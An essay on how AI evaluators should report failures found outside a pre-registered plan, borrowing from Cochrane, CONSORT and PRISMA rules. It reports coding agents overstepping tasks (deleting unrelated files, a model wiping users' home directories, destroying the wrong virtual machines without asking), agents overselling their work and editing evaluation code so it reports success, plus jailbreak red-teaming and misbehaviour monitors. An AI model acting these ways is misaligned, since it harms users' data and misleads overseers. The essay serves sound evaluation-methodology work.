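# Reporting AI failures found outside the evaluation plan

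## Planned and unplanned results in an evaluation

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of tests that a developer or an outside group runs to find out what the system can do and how it fails. Most evaluations follow a plan that sets the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Suppose a team wants to know how often a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files on its own) repairs bugs. The only planned result is the share of repairs that pass the software's own tests. On one task, the agent's repair passes, so the run counts as a success. Later, a researcher opens the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages and commands, to see how long the run took. She notices that the agent deleted a folder nobody had asked it to touch. The plan doesn't cover deleted files, so the team has to decide whether to report the deletion and, if so, where in the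 report to put it.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their task, agents doing file-management jobs modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases while still appearing to finish the work. The researchers could measure this rate because they had planned to check unrelated files in every run. Most benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such a score is the same for an agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository.

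### What a protocol fixes, and when

In medical research, the plan is called the protocol. EUPATI's *Protocol*, a glossary entry for patients, lists what a clinical trial protocol covers: the aims, how the researchers will choose participants and how many they need, what they will measure, how they will limit bias, and how they will analyse and report the data. For an AI evaluation, the protocol is the dated document that fixes, before anyone has seen results, what the team will measure and how it will collect and analyse the data. A pre-specified outcome is a result that the team named and defined in the protocol, such as the share of successful repairs, whereas the deleted folder is an unplanned failure.

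The date of a plan matters because a plan written after the results can be made to fit them. AI evaluators are more exposed to this than most because they write many of their criteria in ordinary language. A criterion such as "the answer shows sound reasoning" is easy to reword after an unwelcome result. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers guarded against this by locking a file for each part of the test before they generated any data, with their predictions, the pass criteria for every stage, the exact prompts and the scripts that judged the answers. They could change a file only by issuing a new version and flagging the deviation in anything they published under it. Clinical researchers have the same arrangement. ACRP's *Protocol*, which quotes the international guideline on trials, counts amendments as part of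 the protocol.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) separates planning from testing more strictly in time. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until one gives the wanted result. The researchers tried out their procedure on 14 existing models, registered the full protocol on 25 March 2026, and then ran it on models released afterwards. Nobody could have seen the results in advance, because the models did not exist yet. The researchers treated the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and the next five as exploratory follow-ups.

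Confirmatory work tests a question that researchers chose before seeing the data. Exploratory work looks for whatever patterns the data show, so it suggests questions without testing them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers label their analyses as confirmatory or exploratory. The template also requires them to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, since trying another takes almost no effort and leaves no trace in the finished paper. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI evaluations, covers an earlier stage by recording whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before anyone built the test.

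### Trials and systematic reviews

The rules for handling unplanned findings are most developed in medicine, and they come from two kinds of study. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo. This tends to spread other differences between people evenly across the groups, including differences nobody knows about, so a later gap in outcomes probably comes from the treatment. Trials are much weaker at catching rare or slow harms, because they are often small and short and may leave out the frail patients most at risk.

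A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, following a protocol that sets which studies count and how the reviewers will combine them. The studies usually exist before the reviewers write the protocol, so a team that goes back through stored transcripts is doing something more like a review than a trial.

Reviewers of medical studies often face the problem of the deleted folder. *Adverse effects* (Peryer, Golder and colleagues, 2024), the chapter on harms in the handbook of the review organisation Cochrane, explains that many harms cannot go into a protocol because nobody yet suspects them. In its acupuncture example, reviewers taking a confirmatory approach might collect data only on skin infection and pain where the needle goes in. Reviewers taking an exploratory approach would collect data on any harm the studies mention. In a hybrid approach, they would name a few harms in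 advance and also say how they will collect and report the others.

Reviewers who take a purely confirmatory approach have no way to handle a harm they did not foresee. Most have accepted that limitation in practice: Peryer and colleagues cite a count in which about 80% of the reviews of harms published between 1994 and 2011 took the confirmatory approach. A purely exploratory approach makes reviewers depend on which harms the original researchers chose to report, and those researchers may have mentioned a harm only because it reached statistical significance.

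### Two questions to ask of any harm

CONSORT, the reporting standard for trials, is a checklist of what a published trial should contain. In the part on harms, *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) ask whether the protocol defined a harm in advance and whether the researchers assessed it systematically. Systematic assessment means checking every participant for the same outcome in the same way, for instance with a standard insomnia questionnaire at set dates. Assessment is non-systematic when an outcome is recorded only if someone notices or mentions it. For an AI system, the equivalent of every participant is every run or every conversation.

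Strictly speaking, Junqueira and colleagues apply the question about assessment only to harms that the protocol defined. But their detailed guidance also covers harms that no protocol named, and a team can ask both questions about anything it finds, which gives four combinations. The examples in the upper row concern GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released in July 2026.

| | Systematic: the same check on every run | Non-systematic: someone noticed or reported it |
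|---|---|---|
| **Defined in advance** | A score for whether GPT-5.6 overwrites data during a test | Users' reports that GPT-5.6 deleted their files |
| **Not defined in advance** | "Overselling", noticed in single coding sessions, then defined and measured across many | One deleted folder, noticed in a transcript from a bug-repair test |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, includes a planned test of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting changes that the testers planted in its workspace. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, when scored only on avoiding overwrites, and equally well when scored on both avoiding them and completing the task.

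A week after OpenAI published that report, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a few cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In most of these cases, the user had given the model full access to the machine without a sandbox, an isolated space that limits what a program can reach. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redirecting the variable that points to the user's home directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake. OpenAI had data loss on its list, but it learned of these cases through individual reports. They may not belong in the upper row if one reads the definition strictly, because the planned test counted overwritten changes in a workspace, and a wiped home directory is arguably a different event.

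The term "overselling" comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The researchers read individual sessions and noticed coding agents suggesting that their work was more complete, or better verified, than the transcript supported. This was not entirely unexpected, since they had set out to find ways agents create a false impression of success. They then defined the behaviour and measured it across sessions from several models. Such a measurement is systematic but still exploratory, because the researchers derived the definition from the data. As a partial remedy, Kirgis and colleagues recommend refining the definition on one set of transcripts, then comparing the resulting labels with human judgements on another set that was not used to write it.

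The deleted folder in the opening example belongs in the remaining cell. One sighting shows that the agent can do this but gives almost no idea of how often it does. Collecting more sightings doesn't establish the frequency either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) assembles 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files, and 39% of them involve deletions. That 39% is a share of reports, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without a deletion.

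Failures in the lower row are not necessarily "unexpected", because a developer can expect a failure and still write no test for it. Junqueira and colleagues advise against the labels "anticipated" and "unanticipated" because readers can't tell from either word whether, when or how anyone collected the events.

### Red-teaming and monitoring after release

Red-teaming is deliberate, adaptive searching for ways to make a system fail. It is hard to place in the grid because the activity is usually planned but the particular findings are not. A protocol can specify who will attack the system, with what access and for how long, but it cannot list the weaknesses they will find. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get a model past its refusals, and committed to continuing automated red-teaming during deployment.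 OpenAI was looking for jailbreaks from the start, but it could not have listed the individual prompts in advance.

Red-teamers also choose what to try next based on what they have just seen, so they do not apply the same check to every run. The number of jailbreaks they find depends on their skill and effort as well as the model's weakness. Their findings can move into the planned row later. For example, OpenAI derived the attacks in its regular jailbreak test from earlier internal red-teaming, and now uses them to compare successive models.

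An open search can also be part of the protocol. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and audited the replies for novel classes of misbehaviour, but found none. This is a small example of the hybrid approach, and the null result carries some information because OpenAI had searched for such misbehaviour.

Monitoring after release can find both kinds of failure. A classifier that scans every conversation for a listed harm produces a planned, systematic count, while ordinary use reveals problems that nobody had listed. Planned and unplanned results can be hard to tell apart, as OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal use shows. The monitor grades the model's behaviour from 0 to 4, and level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to".

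In one case from that monitoring, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran destructive cleanup on those, which may have destroyed unsaved work. The monitor applied a single scale, but level 3 is defined by how serious a failure is, so nearly any kind of failure could qualify. Likewise, a protocol that only requires reporting "serious misbehaviour" specifies very little in advance.

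### A failure of the system or a fault in the test

Before counting the deleted folder against the agent, the team has to rule out that the test caused the deletion. The instructions may have told the agent to clear its workspace, and the testers may have put the wrong folder there.

Faults of this kind can affect many of a benchmark's tasks. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents act as customer-service staff for an airline, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The benchmark's usual measure is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all of several independent attempts, here five. Averaged over 13 agents, this chance was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the tasks without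 errors. These figures imply an average of about 1.6% on the tasks with errors, so the agents almost never passed those tasks consistently.

Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. Dropping such tasks raises the average score whether or not they are faulty, so the size of the increase is little evidence that the correction was justified. The main evidence is their manual check of each task.

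Sometimes the test and the agent are both at fault. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents modified the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of how they had performed. The test was flawed because agents could change its code, and the agents failed by changing it, so a report that mentions only one of these problems is misleading.

### Flaws, incidents and three positions

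A failure that remains after this check may be a flaw, an incident or both. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system for reporting AI problems, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, covering conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not any harm has followed. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. It is useful to count near misses too, making an incident any event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm, though each law has its own narrower definition.

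GPT-5.6's tendency to go beyond what the user intended is a flaw, while the wiping of a user's home directory is an incident. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records the deletions as direct harm to users. If the folder deleted in the bug-repair test was a disposable copy, the deletion revealed a flaw but harmed nobody.

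The team scored the run as a success under its plan, but found the deletion by luck. One view is that only pre-specified results should support the report's conclusions, and that the team should leave the deletion for the next evaluation to test. Another is that the team should report every harm it found, including any it hadn't planned to measure, because a reader who sees only the planned results will think the agent is safer than it is. A third is that the team should first treat an unplanned failure as an incident and quickly warn others it could affect, before anyone decides how it fits in the report.

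## The case for letting only planned results carry the conclusions

If only planned results can support the conclusions, the team could still describe the folder's deletion and label it a chance finding, but it would have to base its conclusion about the agent on the repair score. The argument for this restriction is that a team that chooses its outcomes after seeing the results can pick the ones that support the conclusion it wants.

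A single evaluation of a coding agent can measure many outcomes, such as repairs completed, files changed outside the task, tests edited, and time taken. A new model will look better than the old one on some of these and worse on others, partly by chance, and measuring more outcomes tends to produce more chance differences. After seeing the results, a developer can emphasize the outcomes that improved, or a critic the ones that got worse, without reporting a false number.

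Sometimes the choice is only between two ways of scoring the same test. OpenAI published both scores from its overwriting test of GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had published only the score that also counted whether the model finished the task, readers would not have learned that Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on the other.

Outcome switching means adding, dropping, promoting or demoting outcomes after setting the protocol. It need not be dishonest. A reviewer who has read all the trials of a painkiller may sincerely come to think that pain at six weeks matters more than pain at six months, perhaps partly because of the six-week results. Medical reviewers can have many results to choose from. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, cite a survey of 563 studies of treatments for dementia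 and mild cognitive impairment, in which researchers had assessed cognition 1,278 times using 321 different methods.

### Cochrane's rules on outcomes

Cochrane tries to limit this freedom through numbered standards of conduct, which McKenzie and colleagues list with the reasons for each. Cochrane's *MECIR Manual* (Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews) marks every standard as mandatory or highly desirable. Reviewers must justify departing from a mandatory standard but not from a highly desirable one. Six of the standards concern unplanned findings, and the last column of the table applies them to the coding agent.

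| Standard | Status | What reviewers should do | Counterpart for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C13 | Mandatory | Justify any change to the outcomes or to the criteria for including studies | Explain why the team dropped a task or added a score |
| C14 | Mandatory | Define the critical outcomes in advance, and any other important ones | Name the repair score and at least one harm, such as lost files |
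| C15 | Mandatory | Choose only outcomes that matter to the review's users | Leave out scores that would not affect anyone's decision |
| C16 | Highly desirable | Define acceptable measures in advance | Say what counts as a lost file |
| C17 | Highly desirable | Say in advance how to choose among several measures | Decide which of two overwrite scores comes first |
| C18 | Highly desirable | Fix the time points in advance | Say whether to check the files after each command or at the end |

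C13 does allow some departures from the plan. McKenzie and colleagues expect unforeseen problems, and they want reviewers to make sensible decisions about them, record those decisions and perhaps test whether the result depends on them. They rule out changing the protocol because of what the studies found. Reviewers can abandon a planned meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several studies) because the data cannot be combined, but not because the pooled result is disappointing.

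The deleted folder fits this rule badly. The team wants to add lost files to its outcomes because it saw a lost file, and a strict reading of C13 forbids that. But the same chapter allows reviewers to change their comparisons, or even add new ones, in light of the data they collect, as long as they record the change. I doubt anyone can fully reconcile the two passages. A workable reading is that reviewers may add a question the data raised but may not present it as one they had planned from the start.

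C14 is also softer than the position it supports. Under C14, a review's conclusions should rest "largely" on the critical outcomes, which leaves some room for other evidence. There should be few critical outcomes, and they should normally include at least one possible benefit and one possible harm, so that reviewers cannot plan to look only for benefits. The abstract and other summaries include no more than seven outcomes, counting both critical and important ones.

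For C17, McKenzie and colleagues describe a review of how portion and tableware sizes affect eating. When a study offered several measures, the reviewers first chose the study's own primary outcome, then the measure most directly related to health, then the one covering most of the diet, so that total food eaten came before vegetables eaten. They made these choices without seeing the results. In another review, on feedback to healthcare providers, the last choice was the outcome with the median effect. The reviewers had to look at the results to apply that rule, but they could not use it to favour either side.

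The standards are weakest on harms. McKenzie and colleagues concede under both C16 and C17 that adverse effects may be difficult to define in advance, so the handbook's chapter on harms also offers exploratory and hybrid approaches.

### How reviewers report a change

The MECIR standards cover how reviewers conduct their work. Cochrane had a parallel set for how they write it up until August 2023, when it retired that set and endorsed PRISMA, a reporting checklist for systematic reviews in general. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026) separates conduct from reporting because a clear report cannot improve a badly conducted review, and an unclear one can hide whether the review was done well.

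Cumpston and colleagues ask Cochrane reviewers to describe and explain every change to their planned methods under the heading "Differences between protocol and review". Many of the entries are mundane. For example, a team may have planned to compare subgroups of patients but found too few studies to do it.

*PRISMA 2020*, the current version of the checklist, has an item on amendments, which *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* divides into three parts: what changed, why, and at what stage of the review. The stage matters most for bias, because reviewers who add an outcome before anyone has seen the results cannot have picked it for its result. But the guidance's own example omits the stage. The reviewers in it explain that they lowered an age limit because the age of adolescence had been reduced. They also report promoting adverse events to a primary outcome and demoting the reinfection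 rate, but they give no reason for either change and no date for any of the three changes.

*The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, a protocol for a review of AI systems that sort clinical referral letters, sets out a fuller scheme. It describes a log that will record each amendment's date, the section affected, the nature of the change, the reason, and the expected effect on the findings. An AI evaluation team could adopt this log almost unchanged, adding the date anyone first saw results.

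Failing to mention a legitimate change can also do damage. A systematic review of face masks did not disclose that its authors had edited its entry in PROSPERO, a public register of reviews, on 23 September 2022, after the journal had accepted the manuscript. According to the published *Correction*, an external reviewer later judged the amendments justified but thought the authors should have acknowledged them. Some of the edits, including a reworded review question and a different search strategy, had come from the journal's peer reviewers.

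### How often reviewers switch outcomes

*Bias due to selective inclusion and reporting of outcomes and analyses* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2014) pooled four studies that compared Cochrane reviews with their protocols. Across 485 reviews, 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%) had added, omitted, promoted or demoted at least one outcome. A single sample of 485 would give an interval of about four points either side, so most of the width probably comes from differences among the studies' results.

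Changes to a review's outcomes would suggest bias if reviewers tended to add or promote outcomes whose results turned out to be statistically significant. Page and colleagues estimated that significant outcomes were 1.43 times as likely as others to be added or promoted, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.85, so the data fit anything from a modest decrease to nearly a tripling. The estimate for demotion was 1.26 (0.60 to 2.62). We would expect a figure below 1 if reviewers were demoting outcomes with disappointing results, but the interval is too wide to conclude much.

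In *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010) compared 288 Cochrane reviews from 2006 and 2007 with their protocols and found changed outcomes in 64. Where reviewers had added a primary outcome or promoted an outcome to primary, 14 of 26 meta-analyses gave a significant result, compared with 67 of 206 where nothing had changed, a ratio of 1.66 (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49). This does not prove that reviewers added or promoted outcomes because the results were significant. They may have chosen outcomes that more trials had measured, and pooling more trials makes a significant result more likely.

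Kirkham and colleagues asked the lead reviewers why they had changed the primary outcome, and got a reason for only 28 of the 48 reviews affected. In eight of these, the reviewers made the change after reading the trials' results. In seven, they recognised the outcome's importance before reading the results, and in another seven an editor or peer reviewer recommended the change. These answers depend on the reviewers' memory and candour. Only four of the 64 published reviews explained the change, and none of the eight potentially biased ones did.

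Shah, Egan and colleagues (2020) later made a larger and more representative count in *Outcome reporting bias in Cochrane systematic reviews*. They randomly sampled 350 reviews published between 2007 and 2014, in proportion to each Cochrane group's output, and found discrepancies in 150 (43%). Half of those 150 added a new outcome, 64 redefined one and 45 omitted one. Promotions (23) and demotions (14) were less common.

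They then judged whether the reviewers had made each change knowing the results. They rated 35 of the 150 at high risk of bias and 61 at low risk, and could not find a reason for the remaining 54. Between 10% and 25% of all 350 reviews therefore had a potentially biased change, depending on how many of the 54 were also at high risk.

Shah and colleagues based their "high risk" ratings on timing and did not check whether any conclusion had changed. The ratings also depended partly on disclosure. If reviewers had dropped an outcome because the trials did not report it properly, the rating was low if the review explained this and high if Shah and colleagues had to write and ask. They did not place their own protocol in a public repository, although a version is in the supplement.

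The rise from 22% in Kirkham's sample to 43% in Shah's is poor evidence that reviewers got worse, because Shah and colleagues counted redefined outcomes and Kirkham's categories for primary outcomes did not include them. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, which covers only reviews of a form of light therapy, found a lower rate of altered outcomes. Of 129 registered reviews, 29 departed from their protocols, mostly in minor ways such as searching an extra database, and only five altered their outcomes.

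The evidence that results affect what gets reported is stronger for individual trials. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2013) found three studies in which statistically significant outcomes had higher odds of being fully reported than non-significant ones. In an earlier version, which Kirkham and colleagues cite, the odds were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high.

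In reviews, selection is clearest in the abstract. One study of 182 reviews, included by Page and colleagues, found that significant primary outcomes were 2.66 times as likely as non-significant ones to be completely reported there (1.81 to 3.90). The full text may report everything even when the abstract, which is the part most people read, is selective.

Switching outcomes is common, review authors have seldom explained it, and a reader who finds an unexplained new outcome cannot tell whether it came from a peer reviewer's suggestion or from the results. The case for the rule doesn't require most switched outcomes to be biased, and this evidence doesn't show that they are. However, Page and colleagues found no studies of reviews published after 2009, and Shah's sample ends in 2014, so both sets of figures predate the current checklist.

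### The rule in AI evaluation

A count like Shah's needs protocols to compare with the reports. These would be hard to get in AI evaluation, where reports on new models often omit even basic details of method. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for such reports, developed in consultation with 23 experts and limited for now to benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. In one of their examples, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a modified version of ProtocolQA, an existing benchmark of laboratory protocols, replacing the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Medical reviewers would recognise this as a changed measure. The change may well have improved the test, but outsiders can interpret the score only if they know exactly what changed.

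One of STREAM's criteria requires developers to state what evidence could have falsified their conclusion and whether they had credibly pre-registered that interpretation. A developer that concludes from low scores on easy tests that its model is below a danger threshold must at least say which results or other evidence would have changed that conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues also mention the kind of rule that would settle the interpretation in advance, under which a model crosses the threshold if it reaches a given score in three of five evaluations.

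This criterion addresses a weakness that Cochrane's outcome standards mostly don't cover. A developer can run exactly the tests it planned, get an alarming score, and then decide that the test was a poor guide to real danger. It has reinterpreted the result without switching any outcome. Stating the falsifying result beforehand lets readers see this reinterpretation. Stating it afterwards is worth much less because the developer already knows that the result did not occur, which is why the question about pre-registration matters.

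STREAM, however, lets conclusions draw on more than planned tests. It asks developers to describe other important evidence, including open-ended red-teaming, and in its example text, a fictional developer calls its red-teaming "important evidence" for the risk rating. STREAM is also only a reporting standard, so a developer could meet it fully with a weak evaluation.

Similar disclosures appear in *Evaluation Cards*, which has an entry for a publicly verifiable plan, and in the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, which includes a count of prompt versions. That count matters more in AI than its nearest equivalent does in medicine because an AI evaluator who dislikes a result can change a sentence in the prompt and have a new result within the hour. Trial researchers can choose only among outcomes they measured in the patients they enrolled.

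The ease of running new AI tests also supports the case for waiting. Leaving an unexpected harm for the next drug trial may mean years of delay. A team whose agent unexpectedly deleted a folder could write a short protocol for deletions, run the agent on fresh tasks and have a planned result in days. Waiting works less well when a failure is very rare or depends on how a particular user has set up a machine.

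*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* is the strictest AI example so far, with its protocol for unreleased models. Six models were eligible, but the researchers counted only the first as confirmatory, so they could not lead with whichever gave the most convenient answer. The drawback is that the confirmatory result rests on one model.

### Objections to the rule

Relying on planned results is difficult for AI evaluators because some of their most useful work, above all red-teaming, cannot follow a set plan. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their standard for benchmarks partly because red-teaming is a different method. A defender of planned results can answer that the argument about choosing outcomes applies mainly to rates and comparisons. If a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, other people can confirm that it works by running the prompt, even without a protocol. But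 a protocol is needed to support the claim that a new model is harder to break than the old one, because that claim depends on how long the red-teamers tried and when they decided to stop.

Plans also go out of date. Among the 288 reviews that Kirkham and colleagues examined, the median gap between protocol and review was 24 months, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time. An evaluation plan from early 2025 might not cover agents that run unattended for hours. But a plan doesn't have to name a specific model, as the protocol for unreleased models shows, and it can include fallbacks. McKenzie and colleagues advise reviewers to define a broader outcome alongside a narrow one, such as any indicator of body mass alongside body mass index, in case few studies report the narrow one. A team testing a coding agent could likewise define "files deleted outside the task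 folder", with "any change outside the task folder" as the fallback. The fallback would cover failures that nobody had described when writing the plan.

Some methodologists doubt the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory work. They argue that how well a result supports a claim depends on the claim, the data and the quality of the test, not on when someone wrote the claim down. Registering a careless prediction does not improve it, and if the agent had deleted a folder in 300 of 400 runs, nobody would need to see a protocol to believe that it deletes folders. I think this is right about evidence in general, but readers of a report seldom have all the evidence. They see the outcomes the team reported but not the ones it looked at and left out, and a dated plan gives them some idea of how many were left out. If the team published every transcript and every analysis it tried, the date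 would matter much less.

A harder problem is that whoever writes the plan can also influence the conclusions. If only planned results carry the conclusions, a developer that doesn't plan to count deleted files has ruled out a bad conclusion about them before testing begins. Cochrane guards against this by requiring outcomes that matter to users and expecting at least one of them to be a harm. Kirkham and colleagues also wanted Cochrane's editorial groups to stop reviewers from proceeding until an external panel had examined the protocol. An AI developer that writes its own plan, runs its own tests and publishes its own report may face no such check.

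In the medical evidence, Kirkham and colleagues were looking for reviewers who promoted outcomes that favoured a treatment. By contrast, a developer that reports a deletion found outside its evaluation plan makes its own product look worse, so there is less reason to suspect that it picked the finding to suit itself. There is more reason for suspicion when the finding comes from a competitor or from an outside group that gets more attention for alarming results, or when a developer adds a harm on which its new model happens to beat the old one.

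Defenders of the rule reply to most of these objections that a plan restricts what a team may *call* a result but does not forbid the team to look. Official guidance supports them. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* asks reviewers to report every statistical synthesis they conducted, including unplanned ones. The handbook that Kirkham and colleagues worked with even told reviewers to watch for outcomes whose importance becomes clear only after the analysis, and to include them. So the team can search all its transcripts for further deletions and publish what it finds, provided it does not present the search as a planned test.

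The label still has a drawback, because it affects where a finding appears. Cumpston and colleagues note that some people can read only the abstract of a review, and that reviewers should have specified in the protocol the seven outcomes that qualify for the summaries. A harm found outside the plan and honestly labelled as exploratory can therefore end up in a part of the report that the people it affects never see.

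## The case for reporting every harm, planned or not

Researchers can plan to measure only the harms they already suspect. The team testing the coding agent planned to count successful repairs but not deleted folders, because nobody on the team had thought the agent might delete any. Users may not have thought of this either, and so may not have backed up their files. A report limited to planned outcomes can therefore leave out the harms its readers are least prepared for.

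In *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1*, Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2022) accept that investigators could reduce biased reporting by naming harms in advance, but point out that this is not always possible.

The case for planned results also focuses mainly on researchers who add or promote an outcome that suits them. With harms, researchers can mislead more easily by leaving one out. Peryer and colleagues cite a study that modelled reporting bias in Cochrane meta-analyses from 1990 to 2005. Meta-analyses of benefits were more likely to include a result if it significantly favoured the treatment, while meta-analyses of harms were more likely to include a result if it showed no evidence of harm. Both tendencies make a treatment look better than it is, though the finding depends on the model's assumptions about how bias works. A developer reporting on its own product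 has the same incentive to publish the repair score and leave out the folder.

### Cochrane's three approaches to harms

Cochrane's handbook lets reviewers choose a confirmatory, exploratory or hybrid approach to harms, as long as they state the choice in the protocol. The table shows the handbook's acupuncture example next to a version for the coding agent.

| Approach | Harms in the acupuncture review | Harms in the coding-agent test | Main weakness |
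|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | Skin infection and pain when the needle goes in | Overwritten files and edited tests | Cannot handle a harm nobody foresaw |
| Exploratory | Any harm the studies mention | Anything that looks wrong in the transcripts | Depends on what others recorded, and on choices made after seeing the data |
| Hybrid | Skin infection and withdrawals due to adverse events, plus any other harm in the studies | Overwritten files and edited tests, plus anything else that looks wrong | Keeps the exploratory weaknesses for every harm the plan does not name |

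Peryer and colleagues acknowledge the first two weaknesses themselves. The third follows from those two, because a hybrid review takes an exploratory approach to harms not named in advance.

Roughly 20% of the reviews counted from 1994 to 2011 did not take the confirmatory approach, and these were mainly exploratory. Hybrids are not listed separately, so each was presumably counted under its dominant approach. The pattern is different in a later sample, the 70 reviews of gabapentin (a drug for nerve pain) covered by *Harms in Systematic Reviews Paper 2*. Of these, 26 reported only pre-specified harms, 13 selected harms by a rule such as "the most common harms", and 31 did not say whether they had used a rule.

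Reviewers who take the confirmatory approach can anticipate more harms than its weakness suggests. Peryer and colleagues advise them to choose harms that are plausible given how the treatment works, such as wound infection after surgery or bleeding with a drug that affects clotting. Reviewers can also look for candidates in case reports, product leaflets and patients' posts on internet forums. Harms found in an exploratory review can become the planned outcomes of the next confirmatory one. Similarly, evaluators could use users' reports of deleted home directories to add that harm to the plan for the next evaluation of a coding agent.

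An exploratory approach still needs a plan. Reviewers faced with a long list of harms have to decide which to extract and how to combine them, and Peryer and colleagues want the protocol to describe how they will do this, even if it names no specific harms. A team reading transcripts could likewise decide beforehand how many to read, who will read them and what the readers should record.

One of the two outcomes named in the hybrid acupuncture example, the total number of people who withdrew because of adverse events, is a flawed measure of safety. In the same chapter, Peryer and colleagues warn against using withdrawals this way, because people leave trials for mixed reasons and investigators are under pressure to keep the number down. Such totals can also hide a rare, serious event among common, trivial ones. A count of the coding agent's "runs with any problem" could likewise hide a serious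 failure, because a stray temporary file and a wiped home directory would each add one.

Peryer and colleagues also advise that if a trial report does not mention heart failure, reviewers should generally not record zero cases, because the researchers may never have looked for it. They add that reviewers who did not examine harms in any detail should state that harms were not assessed and avoid implying that the treatment appears safe. A report that gives only the agent's repair score should therefore state that nobody checked for lost files.

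### The rules for trial reports

CONSORT Harms 2022 replaced a version from 2004. Junqueira and colleagues modified 13 items of the main CONSORT checklist and added three, all of which are relevant to the deleted folder.

Under item 6c, trial authors should describe whether and how they identified outcomes that the protocol had not specified, including any criteria for selecting them. The coding team would report that a researcher opened one transcript to check how long the run took, and would state how many other transcripts anyone had read. For harms that someone merely noticed or mentioned, the guidance also calls for the wording of any question put to participants, or a copy of the blank form. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent is the instructions given to the people or language model screening the transcripts.

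Under item 17a2, authors who leave an outcome out of the report should give the reason and say where readers can find the data. Under the third new item, 17c, they should report zero events when they observed no harms. Junqueira and colleagues explain this as a rule for harms that the researchers had defined in advance and checked systematically, which makes sense because a zero means little for a harm the researchers didn't check for.

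They also object to several common words. All harms are "unintended" by definition, so the word adds nothing. Calling a treatment "safe" can suggest that it causes no harm, when the writers may only mean that they think the benefits outweigh the harms. An "attributed" harm is one that somebody has judged the treatment to have caused, and that judgement may be biased if the person knew who received the treatment. They therefore ask authors to report all harms, including those judged unrelated, and to explain who made the judgement and how. AI developers also use "safe" and "unintended" freely.

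The main checklist has since been revised, and harms are now item 27. EQUATOR Network's *Harms*, an online guide to the item, words it as "All harms or unintended events in each group", which still includes one of the discouraged words. The explanation is stricter than that wording and says authors should report systematically and non-systematically assessed harms separately, including the systematic ones even when the count is zero. They should also give the number of participants at risk in each group and make clear whether they are counting people or events. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the published guidance, adds that authors need to report adverse events even when they come from the illness and not the treatment.

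Both versions reject thresholds, such as reporting only harms that affect at least 5% of participants. In a trial with 200 people in each group, a 5% threshold would exclude a harm that affected nine people in one group. Junqueira and colleagues recommend summarizing harms in the main article and giving full details in supplementary material. Authors who use a selection rule should specify it in advance and report it.

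Compliance with the 2004 guideline on reporting harms has been poor. In *Time to improve the reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials*, Junqueira, Phillips and colleagues (2021) combined 13 reviews that had checked trials against it. Among trials published after the guideline appeared, fewer than half met five of its ten items. The share that gave denominators for harms rose from 42% to 54%, but the share that explained how they had collected information on harms went from 45% to 44%, and the share that described their plans for presenting and analysing it fell from 37% to 31%. Readers need both of these last two kinds of information to interpret an unplanned finding. These are crude pooled figures, and the trials before and after 2004 may have differed in other ways.

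### Harms that researchers recorded but did not publish

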